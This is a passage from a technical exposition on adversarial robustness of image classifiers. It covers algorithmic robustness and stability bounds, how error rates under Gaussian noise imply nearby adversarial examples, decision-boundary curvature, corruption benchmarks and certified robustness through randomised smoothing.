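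We can also construct the sets directly. Let Dₙ contain every sample on which the average loss of fₙ is at most its expected loss plus n^(−1/4). By Hoeffding's inequality, a fresh sample falls outside Dₙ with probability at most exp(−2√n/M²), which tends to zero. For any sample in Dₙ, the average loss exceeds the training loss by at most the generalisation gap plus n^(−1/4). If the gap tends to zero, the algorithm is weakly robust.

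The theorem requires little because the definition lets us choose Dₙ after training, so we can pick the samples on which the classifier does about as well as expected. The proof never uses a distance between inputs, and it depends little on what the algorithm learns. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (2012), for example, extends the equivalence to algorithms that learn a measure of distance, with the loss averaged over pairs of examples.

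### Fresh samples and perturbed samples

In the journal version, Xu and Mannor remark that a sample in Dₙ can intuitively be regarded as "a perturbed copy of the training sample set". The comparison is misleading if "perturbed" suggests a small change to each training input. A fresh sample may be far from the training sample, and a slightly changed copy of the training sample may lie outside Dₙ.

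Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a classifier is right everywhere except on 50 intervals, each a millionth wide, centred at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. Its test error is 0.005%, but every input is within 0.01 of an error. Moving each of 10,000 training inputs by at most 0.01 can therefore make the classifier wrong on all of them. In a fresh sample of 10,000 inputs, the probability that all are errors is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰, so Dₙ need not include such samples. The theorem controls only the average loss, so it does not guarantee robustness to attack even though the distribution here covers the whole input space.

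In terms of the earlier decomposition of robust error, the average loss controls test error but not boundary error, which is almost 1 in this example at ε = 0.01. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a related result about how far robust error exceeds the lowest test error that any classifier could achieve. This excess lies between half of and the whole of

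(excess test error) + P[f gives both labels within ε of x].

Unlike boundary error, the second term also counts inputs that f already misclassifies.

Another misreading is to confuse weak robustness with pseudo-robustness, Xu and Mannor's name for algorithmic robustness when only some training examples satisfy the tolerance. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) use the two terms interchangeably in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* and conclude that an algorithm generalises well if and only if it is pseudo-robust. Than and colleagues state that an algorithm can generalise well without being robust, and a small example confirms this.

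Suppose again that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is always positive. A learner cuts the interval into n equal stripes and labels them using the binary digits of its first training input, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. It ignores the other n − 1 examples, which therefore behave like fresh data, so the generalisation gap tends to zero as n grows. But we must choose the cells before we know the digits, and a cell that spans two stripes has a 50% chance of containing both right and wrong predictions. Keeping the loss constant within every cell therefore requires about n cells. With K = n, the sampling term in Xu and Mannor's bound is at least √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, so the bound is uninformative because error rates can't differ by more than 1. Wider cells don't help, because more of the examples then fail the tolerance.

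### A perfect classifier that noise breaks

A milder version of the earlier two-coordinate classifier lets us measure how badly robustness can fail when generalisation is perfect. Let x₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, let x₂ always equal 0, and let the label be the sign of x₁ − 0.5. Compare the classifier that uses this rule with one that uses the sign of

g(x) = x₁ − 0.5 + 100x₂.

Both classifiers have zero training error and zero test error. For the one with the extra term, shifting x₂ in the right direction flips the label once 100|x₂| exceeds |x₁ − 0.5|. Since |x₁ − 0.5| is never more than 0.5, a shift of just over 0.005 can flip the label of any input.

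Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on both coordinates changes g by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ√(1 + 100²), or about 100σ. At σ = 0.1 this is about 10, while the average distance of the score from zero is 0.25. The noise therefore almost completely determines the predicted label, and the error averaged over x₁ is 49%. The table counts the label of the undisturbed input as correct and measures ε in ℓ2 distance.

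| | sign(x₁ − 0.5) | sign(x₁ − 0.5 + 100x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0% | 0% |
| Error under noise, σ = 0.001 | 0.08% | 8% |
| Error under noise, σ = 0.1 | 8% | 49% |
| Robust error, ε = 0.001 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Robust error, ε = 0.005 | 1% | 100% |

The two classifiers agree on every input that can occur under this distribution, so collecting more data from it will never distinguish them. Any robustness guarantee derived from training and test error alone would have to be the same for both.

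Ordinary training does nothing to remove the unwanted term. In gradient descent on a linear model, each update to the weight on x₂ is a multiple of x₂, which is always zero, so the weight keeps its initial value. An initial value of 100 would be unusual, but with many unused directions, small random weights add up. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed this effect in networks with one hidden layer of h units, training only that layer's weights. Suppose that the data leave p of the d input directions unused, and that k hidden units are active at some input in the data subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−p/16), the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least

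√(kp / (2hd)).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35, however large d is. If each coordinate of the input is around 1, the input has length about √d, so a comparatively short move in an unused direction may flip the label.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that a perturbation will change the label, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a perturbation exists when p ≥ 32(h − 1) ln(h²d). For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072), this condition allows at most eight hidden units, so the theorem does not cover networks of practical size, though it supports the mechanism. They also showed that smaller initial weights or an ℓ2 penalty on the weights can make the network more robust in the unused directions. In the planar example, such a penalty would shrink the weight on x₂ at every step, because the data produce no gradient to counter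 it.

### How the sample space changes the verdict

Whether the fragile classifier counts as algorithmically robust depends on which inputs the sample space includes. If it includes only the segment, with its true labels, the loss is zero everywhere, so a single cell is enough for τ = 0. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Xu and Mannor's theorem then limits the generalisation gap to about 0.086.

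If we enlarge the sample space to a unit square around the segment, without changing the data or the classifier, every training example has a wrongly classified point within 0.006. So τ = 1 for any cell that includes all the points that close to an example. With square cells of side 0.0005, the tolerance is zero again for about 95% of the examples, but there are 8 million cells once we split them by label. The bound then falls below 1 only after about 12 million examples. The actual generalisation gap is zero for both the segment and the square.

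The definition does not require cells to be compact, however. For a learner that always returns this classifier, we could put all correctly classified points of the square in one cell and all misclassified points in another. The loss is constant in each cell, so the learner is (2, 0)-robust despite the classifier's fragility. We can therefore draw conclusions about physical disturbances from algorithmic robustness only if the sample space includes the disturbed inputs and each cell keeps nearby points together.

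### Stability under changes to the training set

Algorithmic stability is another property that sounds like resistance to perturbation and implies a small gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, asked how much the learned function changes when someone removes one training example. Let f be the classifier learned from all n examples and f⁻ⁱ the one learned without example i. The algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set, every i and every test example z,

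|ℓ(f; z) − ℓ(f⁻ⁱ; z)| ≤ β.

With probability at least 1 − q, it then satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/q) / (2n)).

The bound is useful when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for support vector machines with a fixed penalty on the weights. The same penalty makes those classifiers less sensitive to changes in their inputs, which may be one reason people confuse the two properties. But stability compares two classifiers at the same test input, not one classifier at two inputs as robustness does.

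A learner that always returns the fragile planar classifier is perfectly stable (β = 0), because removing a training example doesn't change its output. The theorem's bound on its generalisation gap is therefore as small as it can be, but shifting an input by just over 0.005 can flip any prediction.

An algorithm can also be algorithmically robust without being uniformly stable. Xu and Mannor show this for the Lasso, a linear regression method that sets many weights to zero. One training example can decide which of two nearly identical features the Lasso keeps, so its β does not shrink as n grows.

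### Covering the disturbance

The planar example still holds if x₂ varies slightly. Suppose that x₂ is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 0.0001, and the label still depends only on x₁. The fragile classifier's test error rises to just 0.8%, but noise with σ = 0.1 still produces an error of 49%. Tanay and Griffin proposed a similar geometry for real classifiers in 2016. According to the summary in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), they argued that decision boundaries tilt so that they lie close to the data along directions of low variance.

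Test error can reveal this sensitivity only if the data vary about as much as the disturbance does. Xu and Mannor's journal version measures the mismatch for an algorithmically robust learner. If the disturbed inputs follow a distribution Q instead of the training distribution P, and the loss is at most 1, their bound on the expected loss gains the term

Σᵢ |Q(Cᵢ) − P(Cᵢ)|,

where C₁, …, C_K are the cells. In the original example, with cells of side 0.0005 extended over the plane, noise with σ = 0.1 moves about 99.8% of the probability out of the row of cells that contains the data. The extra term is then close to 2, its maximum, and the bound is useless.

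Including the disturbance in the training distribution gives a much simpler guarantee. If a share p of all examples, in training and in testing, comes from Q, then errors on those examples alone contribute p times the error under Q to the test error. Therefore

error under Q ≤ test error / p.

If one example in 20 is noisy, a test error of 0.1% guarantees an error of at most 2% on noisy inputs. Adding the same share of noisy examples (σ = 0.1) to the original planar distribution raises the fragile classifier's test error from zero to about 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for the simple rule. The more robust classifier now generalises better, because the training distribution includes the noise.

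## How errors in random noise imply errors close by

If the test distribution includes noisy inputs, a low test error guarantees a low error rate on them. But unless that rate is extremely low, it still implies that adversarial examples exist. Ford and colleagues argued that image classifiers have errors about as close to ordinary images as their error rates in Gaussian noise predict, so adversarial examples need no separate explanation. They based this argument on an exact formula for flat decision boundaries, a theorem about noisy inputs that holds for every classifier, and measurements on trained networks.

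### The half-space formula

Suppose a classifier labels x correctly and its decision boundary is flat. The error set is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Let r be the distance from x to this plane, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Adding noise ξ produces an error exactly when u·ξ ≥ r. If ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then u·ξ is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The error rate in noise is therefore

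μ = P[u·ξ ≥ r] = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes r positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half.

If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. The formula does not include the dimension d, but the typical length of the noise is σ√d. With three coordinates that length is 0.17, so a typical noisy copy is closer to x than the nearest error is. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, almost 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Nearly all of this length runs parallel to the boundary, and only the small part along u can cause a mistake.

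The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Ford and colleagues give a more demanding example from ImageNet, where changes of ℓ2 length below 5 are almost invisible. The error rate under very heavy noise (σ = 0.6) would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for a flat boundary to be at least 5 away from the image.

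Like the definitions of robustness, the formula assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label. Whether this is true depends on more than the perturbation's size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip that remains recognisable after Gaussian noise or motion blur changes pixels by up to 240 of 255 levels. Another change with the same maximum turns it into an image of a different class. The assumption is therefore reasonable for random noise, but not for every perturbation of the same size.

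### Random directions and the √d factor

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had studied the same geometry in reverse, starting from the distance r and asking how far one must move in a random direction to change the label. If the boundary is flat, a step of length t along a random unit vector v reaches it when t(u·v) = r. In d dimensions, u·v is typically about 1/√d in size, so the step must be about r√d long. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found this √d factor for linear classifiers.

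The two results agree. If σ = r, the noise typically has length r√d, and the half-space formula gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. About √(m/d) of u's length lies in that subspace, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length r√(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the smallest possible one. They tested this prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, with m between d/4 and d/100. The perturbations they found were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

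Dimension has the same effect in regression. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers Gaussian inputs and a target that is a linear function of them plus noise. When the input dimension d is large, requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of perturbations reduces accuracy by almost nothing, while requiring it against the worst perturbation reduces accuracy by an amount that does not vanish. A random perturbation of length ε changes a linear prediction θ·x by only about ε‖θ‖/√d, but the worst one changes it by ε‖θ‖.

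### How flat the boundary must be

Real networks have curved boundaries, and a slight curve matters more in high dimensions because random noise travels so far sideways. Suppose the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R. A random direction would meet the flat version about r√d from x. Over that sideways distance, the curved boundary departs from the plane by about

(r√d)² / (2R) = dr² / (2R).

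This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2. For CIFAR-10, dr/2 is about 1,500 times the distance to the nearest error.

Fawzi and colleagues made the condition exact. They define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is now the largest radius such that a ball of that size fits against every point of the boundary, on both sides. Their theorem extends the √(d/m) rule to curved boundaries, up to constant factors, if

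κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζd).

Here ζ depends on m and on the probability with which the rule must hold. For CIFAR-10, with a subspace of 250 dimensions and a probability of 80%, R must be at least about 80r. For a single random direction, the same formula requires R to be almost 17 million times r. The requirement is this large because a random direction is sometimes nearly parallel to the boundary, which makes the distance to the boundary along it very long. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature on two-dimensional slices through the boundary and found it low enough for subspaces with a thousandth as many dimensions as the full space. That supports the flat approximation but does not verify the theorem's condition, which applies to the whole boundary.

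Later measurements suggest that the boundary's flatness depends on direction. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and significantly curved in very few. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for these few curved directions in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next.

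A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. The boundary near these images must therefore bend or consist of many pieces facing different ways. Paiton and colleagues also measured much more curvature in the directions their attack found than in random directions. A half-space is therefore a better model of how random noise crosses the boundary than of all the errors an attacker can find.

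Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the inputs and made it flatter. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did, which is evidence against using test accuracy as a proxy for the input margin.

### A bound for noisy inputs

No assumption about curvature is necessary if we measure distances from the noisy copies of x instead of from x itself. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns how much probability a set gains when we add all points within ε of it. Let S be any error set, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy x′ falls in it. Then

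P[x′ is within ε of S] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Half-spaces reach equality, so among all error sets with the same noise error, they are the hardest to reach from a typical noisy copy.

To bound the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, set the left side to 1/2. Then Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) is at most 1/2, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ is at most zero, and

median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the half-space formula again, now as an upper limit that applies to every classifier. With 1% error at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. No training method or architecture can avoid this without reducing the error rate in noise. To keep errors more than 0.5 away from most noisy copies at σ = 0.1, a classifier must be wrong on fewer than 3 in 10 million of them. (Other theorems apply similar inequalities to the data distribution itself, which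 yields limits based on ordinary test error.)

The bound does not apply to the clean input x, because x is not a typical sample from the noise distribution. At σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies within about 0.2 of a sphere of radius 5.54 centred on x. A classifier could be right at every point within 5.71 of x and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify only the 1% or so of noisy copies that land outside that radius, but the nearest error to x would be 5.71 away instead of 0.23. The typical noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality.

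Errors in random noise therefore prove that noisy images have adversarial examples. Whether clean images also have them depends on the shape of the decision boundary, so that claim needs support from measurements.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, adversarially or on Gaussian noise, and ImageNet networks trained normally or on Gaussian noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away.

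Most results fell close to that line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those plotted.

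One image shows why errors in random noise imply an error nearby. At σ = 0.05, the model misclassified about 1.7% of the image's noisy copies, from which the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away. PGD found one 0.12 away. Each random error was about 2.8 from the image, but the average of many of them was only 0.33 away and was still an error. Averaging keeps the part of the noise that points towards the boundary and cancels the parts parallel to it, which differ from sample to sample. If the errors fill a half-space, the average of several errors is always another error.

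The formula is less reliable for a single wrong class. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. The estimate for one class does not limit how close errors of other classes can be, and an attack that could produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

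Ford and colleagues also tested the bound for noisy inputs. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit, so a network could increase that distance much further only by making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, most of the adversarially trained network's gain in median distance came from its lower error rate in noise.

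Lowering noise error on new images is hard, even when a network can eliminate it on the training set. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean test images. The gap widens with the amount of noise:

| Noise in training and testing (σ) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
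|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images, not just a few difficult ones, had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. If the boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31. So the kind of generalisation that matters here is generalisation to noisy images.

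### Errors that noise cannot find

A low error rate in noise does not guarantee that errors are far away. Suppose a classifier's only errors near a CIFAR-10 image x form a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 1.5 from x. The nearest error is then 0.5 away. To hit the ball, noise must point into the cone that runs from x to the ball, whose half-angle has a sine of 1/1.5 = 2/3. The share of directions inside such a cone is at most

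½ · (2/3)^(d − 1),

which for d = 3,072 is below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰. Changing σ does not help, because Gaussian noise of any strength is equally likely to point in every direction. At σ = 0.1, the half-space formula would put the nearest error about 5 away or further, ten times the true distance.

A model therefore needs a low error rate in noise to keep errors far from noisy inputs, and also from clean inputs when the decision boundary is nearly flat. A low error rate in noise doesn't guarantee either. This asymmetry also appears in practice. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually outperformed methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations, while those methods were weaker against adversarial attacks.

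Even with a flat boundary, moderate noise reveals very little. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered random points in a ball of radius b around an input that lies a distance r from a flat boundary. The probability that such a point crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − r²/b²)^(d/2).

With d = 3,072 and b = 5r, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, which is compatible with Ford and colleagues' conclusion. An error rate of 1% requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and when the noise is only five times as long, errors practically never occur. Noise can reveal the boundary more easily if typical inputs lie extremely close to it. Sutton and colleagues proved that when two half-balls of data touch along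 their flat faces, the chance of a flip does not vanish as d grows.

They also tested trained networks, using separate two-class problems for the three smaller datasets. They attacked each image and drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images on which at least one random perturbation caused an error.

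| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise missed most of the vulnerable images unless it was very large, as the theory predicts. But on CIFAR-10, the largest noise exposed 41% of them, far more than a flat boundary would allow. The bound at b = 10r is about 10⁻⁷ per sample, so 2,000 samples should have exposed at most about one vulnerable image in 5,000. Either the boundary bends towards the images, or the attack overestimated the distance to it. The second explanation is plausible because the attack followed only one gradient direction per image. If the true distance were half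 as large, each sample would have about a 0.3% chance of crossing the boundary, and 2,000 samples would expose nearly every vulnerable image.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) identifies one weakness of training on noise. Gaussian noise in high dimensions has almost constant length, so training on it reduces the average loss on a thin shell around each image but does not guarantee low loss inside it. A network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and higher loss with less noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because it searches the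 whole ball around each image for the worst-case perturbation.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

If adversarial robustness and noise robustness are linked, training for one should improve the other, and perhaps robustness to other kinds of corruption too. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. The table gives accuracies averaged over five corruption strengths, except in the last row.

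| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

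Both methods raised average accuracy, with the largest gains on noise, where the theory applies most directly. But they sharply reduced accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast. Training with heavier noise (σ = 0.4) lowered average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

The link with noise also gives a quick test of proposed defences. Six published methods for protecting ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work because they made gradients uninformative, so attacks such as PGD failed to find errors that were still there. None of the six improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing for this uses no gradients and would have given reason to doubt them.

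But a defence that works can fail the same test. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. A threshold removes any change too small to cross it, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size. With a threshold at 0.5, for example, noise of σ = 0.3 would turn about 5% of black pixels white. A thresholding network's decision boundary is far from flat, so its error rate in noise is a poor guide to the distance between a clean digit and the nearest error.

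Some disagreement about the benefits of adversarial training comes from the choice of perturbation radius. Kireev and colleagues trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with several ℓ∞ radii. At the usual 8/255 it scored 73.8% on corrupted images, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training, but at 1/255 it scored 82.7%. The radius that protects best against attacks is therefore not the best for corruptions, partly because a large radius lowers accuracy on clean images. Adding noise to only half of each batch also raised the score of noise training from 80.5% to 85.0%. On ImageNet-C, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports that training with well-chosen Gaussian noise helps against corruptions other than noise.

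Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their common perturbations include rotations, translations, flips and hidden patches as well as noise and blur. The half-space argument does not cover rotations or flips, so independence across the whole set does not contradict it. They found a strong overlap between robustness to different types of noise. Networks trained on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise kept at least 96% of their clean accuracy under all three, compared with 79–87% for an ordinary network.

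### Why fog and contrast get worse

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained much of this pattern by frequency. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so relative to the image it mainly disturbs the high ones. Many kinds of blur remove high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter low ones.

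On this account, noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on gradual changes across the image. This helps when a corruption damages the fine detail but hurts when it damages the gradual changes. Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding wave patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images, one pattern at a time. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

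A more direct test is to remove the high frequencies from images before they reach the network, without any adversarial or noise training. This raised accuracy under glass blur from 57% to 88%, but lowered it from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% under contrast changes. Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to produce the same trade-off.

The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the frequency profile of fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. If frequency were all that mattered, the training should have helped. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but cannot ignore the low frequencies, which hold most of the image. *Improving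 robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly notes that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of natural images.

Adversarial perturbations are not confined to one frequency range either. Those that fool ordinary networks contain more high-frequency energy than natural images, which may be why JPEG compression looked like a promising defence. But such networks are also fragile at middle and fairly low frequencies, so an attacker can use those instead. Perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks shift towards low frequencies.

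More varied training reduced the trade-off. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which would have overlapped with the benchmark, and a network trained with the remaining transformations still averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The ordinary network averaged 77%, the noise-trained one 83% and the adversarially trained one 81%. The AutoAugment network also had the highest clean accuracy of the four, at 96.9%, and AutoAugment improved accuracy in fog from 90% to 95%. In this comparison, the network that generalised best to clean images was also the most robust to corruptions on average, though it was more fragile than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

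## How averaging over noise turns accuracy into a guarantee

A classifier that is accurate in random noise can still have errors very close to a clean image, because noise almost never hits a small error region. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the classifier with one that labels many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation below a certain size can change that label, and gave a formula for the size. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same method, but only for smaller perturbations.

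### The procedure and the radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + ξ) = c].

Suppose that the most likely class, A, has probability at least p_A, and that every other class has probability at most p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 length below

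R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.23 for σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99. The half-space formula gives the same number for a 1% error rate, as the distance to f's nearest error when the boundary is flat. The radius here is instead a guarantee about g that holds whatever the shape of f's boundary, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the method as "black-box".

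For a neural network, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

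If 99.1% of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.990. The last step sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which understates the radius when the other votes are spread over many classes. If A has probability 0.7 and no other class has more than 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.090 at σ = 0.1, and the simplified one gives 0.052.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

To prove the theorem for two classes, fix a perturbation δ and suppose we know only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. We need to find how rarely f could give that label to noisy copies of x + δ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat this as a knapsack problem. We must choose a region to label A that has probability p_A around x and as little probability as possible around x + δ. The best choice starts with the points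 z where the ratio of the two densities is lowest. That ratio is

exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²) / (2σ²)).

The squared terms in z cancel, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space bounded by a plane perpendicular to δ. For the region to have probability p_A around x, the plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. It is closer to x + δ by ‖δ‖, so the probability of label A there is

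Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The worst-case probability of label A is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, it falls from 99% at x to 91% at a distance of 0.1, 63% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.23.

The half-space is a possible base classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone. If f is linear, smoothing changes none of its labels and R is exactly the distance to the boundary.

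The radius is also a score margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(P[f(x + ξ) = A]) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in x. Averaging over noise therefore gives a known bound on this constant, which is hard to obtain for an ordinary network.

### From average accuracy to robust error

The theorem concerns one image at a time, but a simple argument extends it to test error. Let μ be f's error rate averaged over test images and noise. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/Φ(−ε/σ) of the images can have an individual error rate of Φ(−ε/σ) or more. Every other image has a radius above ε, so

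Rob(g, ε) ≤ μ / Φ(−ε/σ).

If μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the smoothed classifier's robust error is at most 6.3% at ε = 0.1 and at most 44% at ε = 0.2. Better generalisation to noisy images therefore guarantees better adversarial robustness, but the error rate must be very low. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 22.5% at σ = 0.15, for which the bound is uninformative beyond ε = 0.11. Certifying images one by one usually gives a better result, because errors under noise are concentrated on some images.

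The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, not f. In the earlier example, f's only errors near a CIFAR-10 image fill a ball of radius 1. An attacker can fool f by moving the image into the ball, but noise with σ = 0.1 moves almost every copy back out, so g is right even at the ball's centre.

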